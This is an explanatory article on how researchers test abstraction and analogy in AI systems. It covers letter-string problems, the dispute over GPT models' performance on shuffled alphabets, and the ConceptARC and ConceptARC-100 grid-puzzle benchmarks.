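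Constructed answers are harder to score. A scoring key that accepts only ijll marks hjkk as wrong, although people who give it have taken more of the problem into account. Hofstadter thought casual discussions with a few people were enough to establish which answers are good. Forbus and colleagues objected that this makes it hard for researchers to find out when they are wrong. They also cited experiments by the psychologist Bruce Burns in which people's preferred answers to letter-string problems changed depending on which problems they had already solved. The "best" answer may therefore depend partly on the order of the problems.

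Bongard problems are even harder to score, because two people can word the same concept differently. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a formula instead of a sentence, as in a program by Depeweg and colleagues that Mitchell describes. The formula had to be true of all six frames on one side and none on the other, which a computer can check. But the program's vocabulary could handle only 39 of Bongard's hundred problems, and the program found a suitable formula for 35 of those. A formula that passes the check also may not express the concept Bongard intended.

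Since the formats have different weaknesses, Mitchell recommends testing a system in several domains. Researchers who work on only one domain may produce a system that depends on that domain's peculiarities. Forbus and colleagues give an example from the 1970s, when vision researchers worked with perfect line drawings of blocks. Some wrote programs that assumed all lines were straight and ended at well-defined corners, and these programs often could not operate on anything else. If a system does well on both letter strings and grids, its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of either format, although its training data could still have included both.

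### Hand-made and generated items

Mitchell also recommends that systems should need little or no training on the task, because the point of abstraction is to handle a new case after seeing very few examples. Chollet similarly wanted a test to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance". Otherwise developers can raise the score by adding training data, and it stops measuring how the system handles something new.

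The test items should also be hidden from developers and replaced from time to time. If a hidden set stays fixed, developers who submit many versions of a system and keep whichever scores best will gradually fit the system to the items without ever seeing them.

Mitchell wants tests to measure robustness as well as accuracy. Suppose a system recognises the concept "steadily increasing" in a row of three groups containing one, two and three dots. The tester should add irrelevant marks, replace the growing number with a growing size or a darker shade, and extend the row to ten groups. A system that succeeds only with three groups of dots may have learned something much narrower than the concept.

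All this requires many new items, and Mitchell thinks people should write them, which is slow work. Chollet wrote the thousand ARC tasks by hand. A test that covers many concepts may have only a few items for each, which makes the scores imprecise. If a system solves eight out of ten items on a concept, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar items runs from about 49% to 94%. With 800 out of 1,000, it would run from about 77% to 82%.

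A computer program can quickly generate a thousand items, but they may be less varied than they look. Mitchell describes the Procedurally Generated Matrices, a set of Raven-style puzzles by Barrett and colleagues, with 1.2 million for training and 200,000 for testing. To make each puzzle, their program chose one to four triples, each combining a relation, an object type and an attribute, and then filled in the other details.

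This kind of method can produce many puzzles from few combinations of rules. For example, a generator that has ten triples and uses one to four of them in each puzzle has only 385 possible combinations (10 + 45 + 120 + 210). A million puzzles would repeat each combination about 2,600 times on average, with different figures. A network could learn the 385 combinations and then only have to recognise which one a puzzle used. Mitchell warns that a system may in effect reverse-engineer the generator in this way instead of learning to solve such problems in general. The narrow confidence interval would then be accurate for the generator's puzzles but could be badly wrong about the system's grasp of the concept.

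The results for these matrices fit that concern. Barrett and colleagues' best network scored 63% when the training and test puzzles could use the same triples. Networks did notably worse when the test puzzles used triples or attribute values that were absent from training. Zhang and colleagues made a more varied set, RAVEN, on which the same type of network scored 15%, barely better than guessing. They suspected that the earlier set's large size and limited diversity had let networks score well by fitting its puzzles closely rather than by reasoning. However, RAVEN had far fewer training puzzles, which may explain part of the drop. The results on unfamiliar triples are better evidence because the training and test puzzles came from the same generator.

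Hand-made items can contain shortcuts too. Mitchell suggests checking them with methods such as adversarial filtering, which discards items that a simple model can answer from superficial patterns. Another compromise is to write each rule by hand and let a program vary only details that should not matter, such as which letters appear. A thousand such variants would give a precise score for only one rule, and someone would still have to write each new rule by hand.

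## What did letter-string tests show about language models, and why is it disputed?

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or outperformed a group of 57 undergraduates on letter-string problems. When other researchers set the same kinds of problem in an unfamiliar alphabet, GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems were really testing whether the models could count. Newer models have since replaced these, but the disagreement is about how to interpret a failure, so it could arise with any model.

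### The 2023 result

The problems used six kinds of change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, gives an example of each.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Replace the last letter by its successor | abcd → abce |
| Replace the first letter by its predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcd → abcd |
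| Repair a sequence with one wrong letter | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest problems, the target is another run of letters, such as ijkl. Harder problems also change the target, for instance by doubling its letters, reversing them or inserting irrelevant ones, and the hardest combine three of these changes. In one of the hardest, abc becomes abd, and the solver has to change llxkkxjjxiix in the same way. A solver who ignores the x's, treats each pair as one letter and reads from right to left gets mmxkkxjjxiix.

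The students' scores varied widely, but GPT-3 beat their average on most types of problem without any training on the task ("zero-shot"). Like the students, it did worse as the problems became more complex. Webb, Holyoak and Lu suggested that it might have developed mechanisms similar to those behind human intelligence.

Hodel and West (2024) disputed both conclusions in *Response*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had acknowledged during peer review that many web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 may have seen similar ones in training. Training data could also explain the pattern of difficulty. If people find complex problems hard, they may publish fewer solutions to them, which leaves a model less to learn from.

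Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that they had written many of their items from scratch. In one, the model had to work out what "cold cool warm" should become if pqr becomes pqs. It is very unlikely that this item was already on the internet with its answer, "hot". The reply is strong against the charge that GPT-3 had memorised answers but weaker against approximate retrieval, because a model's training data could have included many successor puzzles and lists of temperatures.

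### A shuffled alphabet

To test how far GPT-3 depended on familiar material, Hodel and West put the 26 letters of the alphabet into a random order, which starts with x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n and finishes with p, d, i, c, s, e.

They printed this alphabet above each problem and told the solver to use it. Suppose that bfzt changes to bfzn, and the task is to change pdic in the same way. The change from t to n looks arbitrary in the ordinary alphabet, but in the new one b, f, z, t and n come one after another, so the change replaces the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i, c and s also follow one another, so the answer is pdis.

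Wrong answers to this item help show how the solver reached them. A solver who works out the rule but applies it using the ordinary alphabet gives pdid, and one who merely copies the new letter gives pdin. Because the alphabet was new, the right answer is very unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Researchers call such variants counterfactual tasks.

Hodel and West also widened the step from one letter to two, so that abcd changes to abcf and ijkl to ijkn. Their participants, 121 students at the University of Washington, each solved six ordinary problems, six with the wider step, and six with both the wider step and the shuffled alphabet. The students were about equally accurate on all three sets, but GPT-3 was not. With both modifications, it got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the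 answer contains only letters already in the target.

Hodel and West showed the new problems to Webb before they recruited the students, and he expected people to find them much harder too. The students' results went against that prediction. But Hodel and West do not treat the gap between the students and GPT-3 by itself as evidence about reasoning. They point out that adults would probably outscore children on these problems, and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. They used the students only to confirm that the problems were reasonable, and based their case on GPT-3's decline from one version of the problems to another.

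### How much the alphabet matters

Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of their usual places, making seven different alphabets for each number. They also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online, gave each of them 14 problems, and set the same problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, was as follows:

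| Alterations to the form of the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those problems are of little use for measuring the alphabet's effect.

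The averages cover different mixes of problems for people and models. Symbols made up 14% of the simplest problems that people solved (268 of 1,876) but only 2% of those given to each model (40 of 2,140), which makes the models look better by comparison. The near tie in the second row is also misleading. GPT-3's 33.3% excludes the symbol problems with one alteration because the model was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran them. The 35.8% for people includes those problems, on which people did much worse.

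GPT-3's scores on the original problems were close to those from 2023, but this time people beat it on the simplest problems even in the ordinary alphabet. The online participants did better than the UCLA students, which Lewis and Mitchell attribute to differences in procedure or in who took part. Whether a model reaches "human level" on these problems therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

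To check whether the models did badly because the instructions were unclear, Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts, including one adapted from the instructions they gave to people, with a worked example. They reported results for the prompt that gave every model its best score. They also ran a "counterfactual comprehension check", in which they showed a model one of the new alphabets and asked which letter comes after, or before, a given letter. GPT-4 was right every time about the next letter, and 97% of the time about the previous letter when one or both of the two letters had moved. The older models were less reliable. For moved letters, GPT-3 named the next one correctly 82% of the time, and GPT-3.5 the previous one 75% of the time.

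This check is stricter than Hodel and West's, which tested whether GPT-3 could still solve some problems after smaller modifications. They counted it as a pass if accuracy stayed above 30% of the original level, but GPT-3 failed to meet even this threshold on predecessor problems in the shuffled alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. Some followed a consistent rule other than the intended one, such as copying the new last letter from the example. These made up 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting them as correct would raise scores on the simplest problems to roughly 85% for people and 57% for GPT-4, though this is only a rough guide because the sample did not reflect how often each error occurred. The gap between people and GPT-4 therefore does not come mainly from accepting only one rule as correct. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also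 made mistakes that very few people made, such as reversing the target or using the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one.

### Digit matrices and stories

The 2023 study covered other kinds of analogy, and Lewis and Mitchell retested two of them. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented digit matrices as a text version of Raven's matrices. In this one, each row contains the same three digits in a different order, so the missing digit is 5:

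[2] [5] [6]
[5] [6] [2]
[6] [2] [ ]

Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position in some of these matrices and replaced the digits with symbols in others.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat people on the original matrices and did almost as well when symbols replaced the digits, which counts against the idea that they had only learned patterns of familiar digits. The symbol set left out matrices in which the digits rise or fall along a row, because symbols have no natural order. Moving the blank lowered each model's accuracy by about 33 percentage points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 apparently understood the new layout, since it correctly located the blank in all nine test matrices. GPT-3.5 did so in six.

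The blank's position doesn't change the rule, but it may matter because of how language models work. A model can fill a blank at the bottom right by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but to fill one in the middle it has to use what comes after the blank as well as what comes before.

The story problems came from earlier work by Gentner and colleagues. Each has a source story and two candidates, and the solver must choose the better analogy. In one source story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to get some to check, but is disappointed to find them too high to reach. In the correct candidate, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but is disappointed to find them too expensive. In the incorrect one, Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring anyway. The two candidates have the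 same character, objects and events but different causes and effects.

In the 2023 data, GPT-4 got 16 of 18 problems right (89%) when the correct story came first, but only 11 (61%) when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found the same bias when they repeated the test, with 18 right in one order and 13 in the other. People scored 78% in both orders. The order should not affect a solver who compares the causes in the two stories, so at least some of GPT-4's correct answers probably depended partly on the correct story's position. However, the difference in each study was only five problems, and both studies used the same 18.

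Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a possible shortcut, since the correct story often matched the source sentence by sentence while the incorrect one did not. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. People may therefore have been using the shortcut too, and 18 stories are too few to establish that GPT-4 relied on it more.

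Later models have done better on these stories. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT and Llama models matched or beat people on most of the 18 problems, with four notable exceptions. The proposed explanation is that the models struggled when the two candidates suggested conflicting analogies.

### The counting reply

Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 does badly with a shuffled alphabet, but they deny that this shows a weakness in analogy. They argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting along a list, and language models are known to count poorly.

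To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, qahv changes to qahm and the target is kwbf. Without being told to use code or pay attention to positions, GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position, counting from zero. The example became 12, 13, 14, 15 → 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, applied the same change to kwbf, and correctly answered kwbt.

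When it could use code, GPT-4 did about as well as the roughly 200 people Webb and colleagues tested. If people and GPT-4 were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would turn up about half the time (P = 0.496).

That result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only 120 problems and GPT-4's success was uneven. GPT-4 got 70 of the problems right, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 67%, so its true accuracy could have been well above or below that of people. It solved 19 of 20 successor problems but only 6 of 20 sorting problems, and none of the 20 in which it had to repair a sequence. Most of its answers to the repair problems and some of its sorting answers did follow a valid alternative rule. For example, if xklyw changes to xylkw, the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. For the target hrqaj, sorting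 gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj.

The other reason is that the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, but they set no such limit on the version with code, which usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement could therefore have come from the reasoning.

The published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), addresses this problem by adding a condition in which GPT-4 could write out its reasoning but not run code. Reasoning alone helped somewhat (P = 0.004), but GPT-4 still did far worse than people and clearly worse than it did with code. With code, it again did not differ detectably from people (P = 0.92). Webb and colleagues also tested the version that could run code after telling it not to. Its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as the 21.7% for GPT-4 without the ability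 to run code, so running code did make the difference.

Contamination does not seem to explain the improvement either. Hodel and West's problems were already public when OpenAI collected the training data for this version of GPT-4, so Webb and colleagues tried a second, newly shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 with code did about as well on it.

### Is counting part of the problem?

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that a solver needs to know letters' positions, such as that b is the sixth letter of the new alphabet and p the twenty-first. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what a successor is and see which letter follows which. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string domain, so a solution that subtracts one position from another misses the point of the test.

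Their comprehension check, in which GPT-4 could always name the next letter, seems to support them, but it tests only part of what the item about bfzt and pdic requires. The solver has to notice that n is the successor of t, and then find the successor of c. The check covers only the second step, and it names the relation for the model by asking for the "next" letter. Webb and colleagues have evidence about the first step. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances from two back to two forward, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random within that range.

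Webb and colleagues treat this as a failure of counting. But when the step is one letter, noticing that n comes straight after t means noticing the relation the analogy depends on. Someone who agrees with Lewis and Mitchell could take the same 10.8% as evidence that GPT-4 often failed to see the abstract relation until code expressed it as a pair of numbers. The counting explanation is more convincing for the wider step, where the solver must see that exactly one letter has been skipped. People also found those problems harder in Webb and colleagues' experiment, although Hodel and West's students had not. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by the wider step, it got nine of ten problems wrong because it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it. It used code on the other problem and got it right.

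Another problem with the code experiment is that both sides could have predicted its result. Code should help if GPT-4 can reason by analogy but cannot count, because the code does the counting. It should also help if GPT-4 can only handle familiar patterns, because it turns a strange sequence of letters into an ordinary sequence of numbers. The improvement is about equally likely under both accounts, so it is poor evidence for either.

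Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones, that this is much of what analogy is for, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. The answer is partly convincing, especially as a reply to Mitchell, who has long argued that finding the right description of a situation is a large part of making an analogy. But looking up positions in a list is one of the most common operations in programming, and GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of code, so the choice may not have needed much insight.

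### Auxiliary demands

Webb and colleagues argue that counting is an auxiliary demand of the shuffled alphabet, like having to read the letters from a blurred image. They cite a 2024 paper by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, and compare the problem with testing young children or animals. They also point out that abilities that go together in people don't necessarily go together in machines. Almost any adult who can solve a letter-string problem can also count to 26, so nobody designing a test for people would think to separate the two.

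Almost any failure can be attributed to an auxiliary demand. Someone could say that the moved blank tests the ability to fill gaps in text, or that the story problems test resistance to a preference for the first option. So each proposed demand needs evidence of its own. Webb and colleagues provided some evidence for counting by measuring counting ability separately and by supplying a tool for it.

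Unfamiliar problems that require no counting would be more informative than further tests with code. If a model fails with shuffled alphabets but does well, without help, on such problems when they are equally unfamiliar, that favours Webb and colleagues. If it fails those too, or still fails with shuffled alphabets after showing that it can measure distances in them, that favours Lewis and Mitchell.

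Counting explains part of the models' trouble with shuffled alphabets, but it cannot explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. GPT-3 did worse when Hodel and West widened the step in the ordinary alphabet, as the counting account predicts, although sequences that skip letters are probably also rarer in text. GPT-4 did well on the matrices with symbols in place of digits, which were unfamiliar but needed no counting. The matrices with a moved blank needed no counting either, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell by two-fifths. This result is the hardest for Webb and colleagues to explain, and the 2025 version of their reply does not discuss it. They also have not tried GPT-4 with code on alphabets made of symbols, where Lewis and Mitchell found the steepest decline.

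### Children and newer models

Comparisons with children can help show whether the altered problems are too hard. Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave adults, children and several language models a small set of letter-string problems and variations on them. Lewis and Mitchell report that the models did poorly on the variations compared with people.

Children also took part in a much larger study of verbal analogies, in which the solver completes a pair of words. If stable goes with horse, what goes with chicken? An adult thinks of where the animal lives and answers "chicken coop", while a young child may answer "egg" because the words are associated. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* tested eight language models on 872 of these problems in Dutch, which 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved online. The models did at least as well as the children. After controlling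 for answers that association alone could produce, the researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on association, as young children do. But the models made different errors from children, and association did not fully explain the models' higher scores.

Some later language models have shown the same weakness with changed alphabets. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, became less accurate as the alphabet moved further from its usual order. However, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies between strings of symbols and meaningful content, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. The survey cautions that this was a single experimental set-up. In September 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a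 Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) still used letter strings, with the alphabet in its normal order, to study the inner workings of small models.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of people with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 on shuffled alphabets, symbol alphabets or digit matrices with a moved blank. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work. In the closest work, Camposampiero and colleagues tested two early reasoning models on number versions of Raven's matrices, but kept the blank in its usual place.

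Two studies from 2026 tested models on other unfamiliar material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models, including Qwen with and without written-out reasoning. They chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text and gave no examples of correct output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. This is good evidence that models can do more than repeat superficial patterns. But the prompt stated each rule, whereas the solver of a letter-string problem has to work the rule out from an example.

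*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) came closer to testing the worry about familiarity by comparing genuine riddles, which need an inventive answer, with altered versions that look like riddles but need a literal one. People reasoned inventively on 63% of the genuine riddles and 12% of the altered ones. Language models changed their approach significantly less, and their typical mistake was to give inventive answers to the altered riddles.

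A reasoning model would probably do much better than GPT-4 did on shuffled alphabets, because it could write out the shuffled alphabet and move along it letter by letter. But a high score on these problems alone would not settle the argument, because Webb and colleagues could credit it to better counting, and Lewis and Mitchell could ask what happens when something other than the alphabet changes. Moving the blank would be a more useful test for such a model, since people find that version no harder than the original and it requires no counting.

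## How can grid puzzles test a concept rather than a single rule?

The demonstrations in an ARC task define one rule, such as "output the colour of the topmost stripe". A system that solves the task may have the concept "top", or it may have a procedure that works only on stripes. To find out which, a tester can set tasks with different rules that use the same concept, such as extracting the highest of several shapes or moving a shape below a line.

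Moskvichev and colleagues point out that the original ARC is poorly suited to testing a concept. Chollet did not organise the tasks by concept, and nearly all of the 800 published tasks have only one test input.

### Many tasks for one concept

Odouard and Mitchell proposed in 2022 that testers first choose the concepts a system should know, then write problems that use each concept in as many different ways as possible. Their example is "barrier", which covers chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs. Someone who could recognise only fences as barriers would not have the concept.

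The first test of the method used new RAVEN puzzles about sameness and progression. Two networks did much worse on these than on the original set. They often failed on puzzles similar to ones they had solved. For example, the better network could follow a progression in the number of sides of a figure or in its size, but failed on a matrix in which the number of figures increased.

Odouard and Mitchell's second trial used the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition, where it solved about 19% of the hidden tasks. They picked published tasks the program had solved, worked out which concept a person would probably use for each, and wrote variations. In one solved task, the solver had to give the colour of the topmost stripe. Its variations included extracting the topmost object and moving an object below a stripe. In another solved task, every object moved to a red boundary, and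 one variation was to pick out the horizontal stripe that reached a blue boundary.

With three guesses per task, the program solved 4 of the 14 variations on top and bottom (29%) and 1 of the 12 on boundary (8%). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 12% to 55% and from about 1.5% to 35%, so these results don't show that the program was better at one concept than the other. Odouard and Mitchell offer them only as an illustration. The results do show that success on the original tasks poorly predicted the program's performance on other tasks about the same concepts.

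### ConceptARC

ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, applies the method on a larger scale. It covers 16 concepts that also occur in the published ARC tasks. Some are spatial, such as "inside and outside" or "center", and others are operations, such as copying, counting or completing a shape. The researchers wrote ten tasks for each concept by hand and gave each task three test inputs, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 inputs.

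The tasks for a concept have little in common besides that concept. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines with the same orientation, and in a third the solver compares the two halves of a grid. A procedure that compares halves would not help with the line task.

The researchers also made the tasks easy for people, because a test that nearly every system fails can't show which systems are better. The two best programs in the 2020 competition had scored 21% and 19% on the hidden ARC tasks, but their ConceptARC scores differed widely.

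| Solver in 2023 | Average over the 16 concepts | Worst concept | Best concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% (order) | 97% (clean up) |
| First-place program | 51% | 23% (copy) | 77% (extend to boundary) |
| Second-place program | 28% | 3% (top and bottom in 3D) | 57% (top and bottom in 2D) |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% (extract objects) | 33% (center) |

Every solver had three guesses at each test input. The human scores come from 415 people recruited online. The researchers excluded another 67 who failed very simple tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. Many of the mistakes made by the 415 were near misses. For example, one person copied an object into the right place but also deleted the original. The programs' mistakes were harder to interpret.

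Those machine scores are now out of date. When Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the grids as text, it got 77.1% of the test inputs right on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as images.

A few ConceptARC tasks are ambiguous, and in a few the right answer is a copy of the input, which a program might produce by default. Moskvichev and colleagues rely on the variety within each group of ten tasks, since a shortcut that works on one task is unlikely to work on most of them.

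With only ten tasks for each concept, the scores for single concepts are also imprecise.

### Building 1,600 new tasks

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and developers now use it to build their systems. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced a tiny network for solving puzzles, reports adding all 160 tasks to the network's training data. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes a program without a neural network that searches for rules written in a special-purpose language. The team used ConceptARC to find out what the language lacked, and added operations by hand until the program could solve nearly all the tasks. This is a reasonable way to develop a program, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the program would handle a concept its designers had not prepared it for.

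To provide more tasks, and ones that no model had seen, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the same 16 concepts. The generator builds every task from three parts:

- The layout describes the input scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers around it.
- The selector picks out what will change, such as the objects inside the rectangle.
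- The action makes the change, such as recolouring those objects green.

Together, these three parts make a task about "inside and outside". If the selector picks the objects above a reference object instead, the task is about "above and below".

Each concept restricts which combinations of parts the generator may use. Eight of the concepts, including "inside and outside", mainly restrict the selector, while the other eight, including "count" and "extend to boundary", mainly restrict the action. The parts must also be compatible, so a selector that needs a container works only with layouts that have one.

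The finished combination is a small program that can produce any number of examples of its rule. For each rule, Mondorf and colleagues used three examples as demonstrations and ten as test inputs, for a total of 16,000 test inputs. The demonstrations must vary in relevant ways, such as the shape or number of the objects, to rule out some simpler alternatives to the intended rule.

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a program could write interesting, varied tasks about a concept without already understanding it. ConceptARC-100 does not really contradict them, because people used their own understanding of the concepts to design the parts and the restrictions. Those parts also limit how varied the tasks can be, although the generator can reproduce every task in the original ConceptARC.

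The researchers reviewed every task during generation. A research assistant then judged whether each task's demonstrations and test examples followed a consistent rule, and whether the demonstrations determined that rule. The assistant rejected 6.2% of the tasks, which the researchers corrected. A second audit found 1,596 of the 1,600 tasks valid, and the researchers revised the other four. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts also labelled each task, and chose the intended concept 96.75% of the time. Some overlap between concepts is unavoidable, since finding how many objects are inside a box involves both counting and containment.

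These checks give good evidence that a person would see the intended rule. Another rule could still fit the three demonstrations, though, and a model may find one that no person would think of.

### Getting all ten inputs right

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on grids written as text. They allowed one attempt at each test input and averaged the results over three runs. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.48% of the inputs correct, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. The weakest, Qwen3-8B, scored 4.04%. All eight have publicly available weights. The researchers left out closed models so that others could reproduce the results, and because they are concerned about the field's growing reliance on proprietary systems. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so these scores don't show how well the best current AI can do.

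With ten test inputs per task, the tester can also measure how often a model gets all ten right. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one input right on 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%.

To interpret these numbers, it helps to compare them with two extremes. At one extreme, success on one input has no connection with success on another, and every input has the same 63.48% chance. The model would then fully solve

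0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

or about 1% of the tasks. At the other extreme, the model either finds a rule that works on every input or gets every input wrong, so it would fully solve 63.48% of the tasks and get nothing right on the rest.

| | Unconnected successes | All or nothing | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one input right | 99.996% | 63.48% | 93.21% |
| All ten right | 1.1% | 63.48% | 23.17% |

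The model's results lie between the two. It partly solved about 70% of the tasks, and on those it solved an average of 5.8 out of ten inputs.

23.17% is far above 1%, so the model's successes cluster in certain tasks. This could mean that it found a working rule for some tasks and not for others, but any mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce clustering. Suppose a model gets each input right 97% of the time on three tasks in ten, and 49% of the time on the rest. It would average about 63% and fully solve about 22% of the tasks, which is close to the real result. Even if the model did find a rule, it may not be the intended one, because an unintended rule that works on all ten inputs earns the same score.

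A model can also fail one input out of ten even though it has the right rule. If it slips on 5% of inputs, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Requiring every answer to be right becomes a stricter measure as the number of test inputs grows.

Unsolvable test inputs are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Besides the two audits, Mondorf and colleagues report that for 68.88% of the tasks, at least one model solved all ten inputs. That is almost three times the share Qwen3.5-27B solved alone.

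### Why a model solves only part of a task

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models often fail to apply the rule they have inferred consistently. Some evidence suggests instead that the models have inferred only part of the rule. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to the original ARC tasks. They started with a program for each correct rule, had a language model propose small changes to it, and kept only the changed programs that exactly reproduced a wrong answer a person or model had given. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers, from both people and reasoning models.

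Of the human errors that programs could reproduce, 20.9% matched a program that fitted some but not all of the demonstrations. In one case, the program selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which gave the right output in the first two demonstrations but not the third. A solver that applied such a rule consistently would get some test inputs right and others wrong. Matching an error to a program doesn't prove that the person used that rule, because several programs often produce the same wrong answer.

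Another possibility is that the model has no single rule for the task. Mondorf and colleagues asked for a separate response to each test input, so the model had to work out the rule from the demonstrations ten times. It may not have reached the same rule each time. Beger and colleagues found signs of this when they ran three models three times on 48 ConceptARC test inputs. They sorted the models' stated rules into intended, unintended and incorrect, and the category was the same in all three runs for only about 55% of the inputs.

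A tester could separate these explanations by repeating each input many times. If the model fails on the same inputs every time, it probably has a partial rule. If it fails on different inputs each time, it is either making slips or changing its rule, and asking for all ten outputs in one response would help show which.

Random variation does not fully explain partial success in every system. BDH-CQ, a small network from the company Pathway, gave identical outputs when its developers repeated identical requests on ARC tasks. Yet Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that the network solved only one or two of the three test inputs on 52 of the 160 original ConceptARC tasks. For the concept "copy", it got about two-thirds of the inputs right but fully solved only two of the ten tasks, even though its training data included ConceptARC.

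To look for a cause, Engdahl and colleagues wrote new tasks that required sorting coloured bars by height. The demonstrations contained two to four bars. The network was almost always right with up to five bars, but got 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one demonstration with eight bars raised its score on a set of eight-bar inputs from 0 to 13 out of 24. A tester who used only short rows would have concluded that the network had learned to sort. Ten inputs therefore test a rule well only if they differ in ways that might show that the solver has learned a narrower one.

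It is also unclear how consistent people are. In the 2023 study, each participant saw only one of the three test inputs for a task, and Mondorf and colleagues report no human scores on the new tasks. People would probably do much better than 23% on tasks this simple, but no one yet knows how often a typical person would get all ten right.

### Which concepts are hardest?

The models did worst on "count", "order" and "same and different", which require comparing or counting things, and better on concepts that depend mainly on position. Qwen3.5-27B's scores on the two test sets suggest that the evidence is stronger for some of these three weaknesses than for others.

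| Concept | ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Above and below | 93.3% | 73.4% |
| Complete shape | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| Order | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 95.6% | 36.3% |
| Count | 91.1% | 33.3% |

"Order" was this model's worst concept on the original set and one of its worst on the new one. It was also the hardest concept for people in 2023. The other two concepts were among the model's better ones on the original set, so a tester who had only those tasks would have reported that the model could count.

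For "count", Mondorf and colleagues suggest that how the solver has to show the total may be responsible. In the original tasks, the output was typically a separate bar whose length gave the total. In the new ones, the solver has to draw the total as coloured bars or stripes on top of the input grid. This may be harder or less familiar for reasons unrelated to counting, which would make it an auxiliary demand. The researchers recorded the layout, selector and action for every task, so a tester could compare these tasks with others that require similar drawing but no counting. If models draw stripes well when the number is fixed, counting is probably the difficulty.

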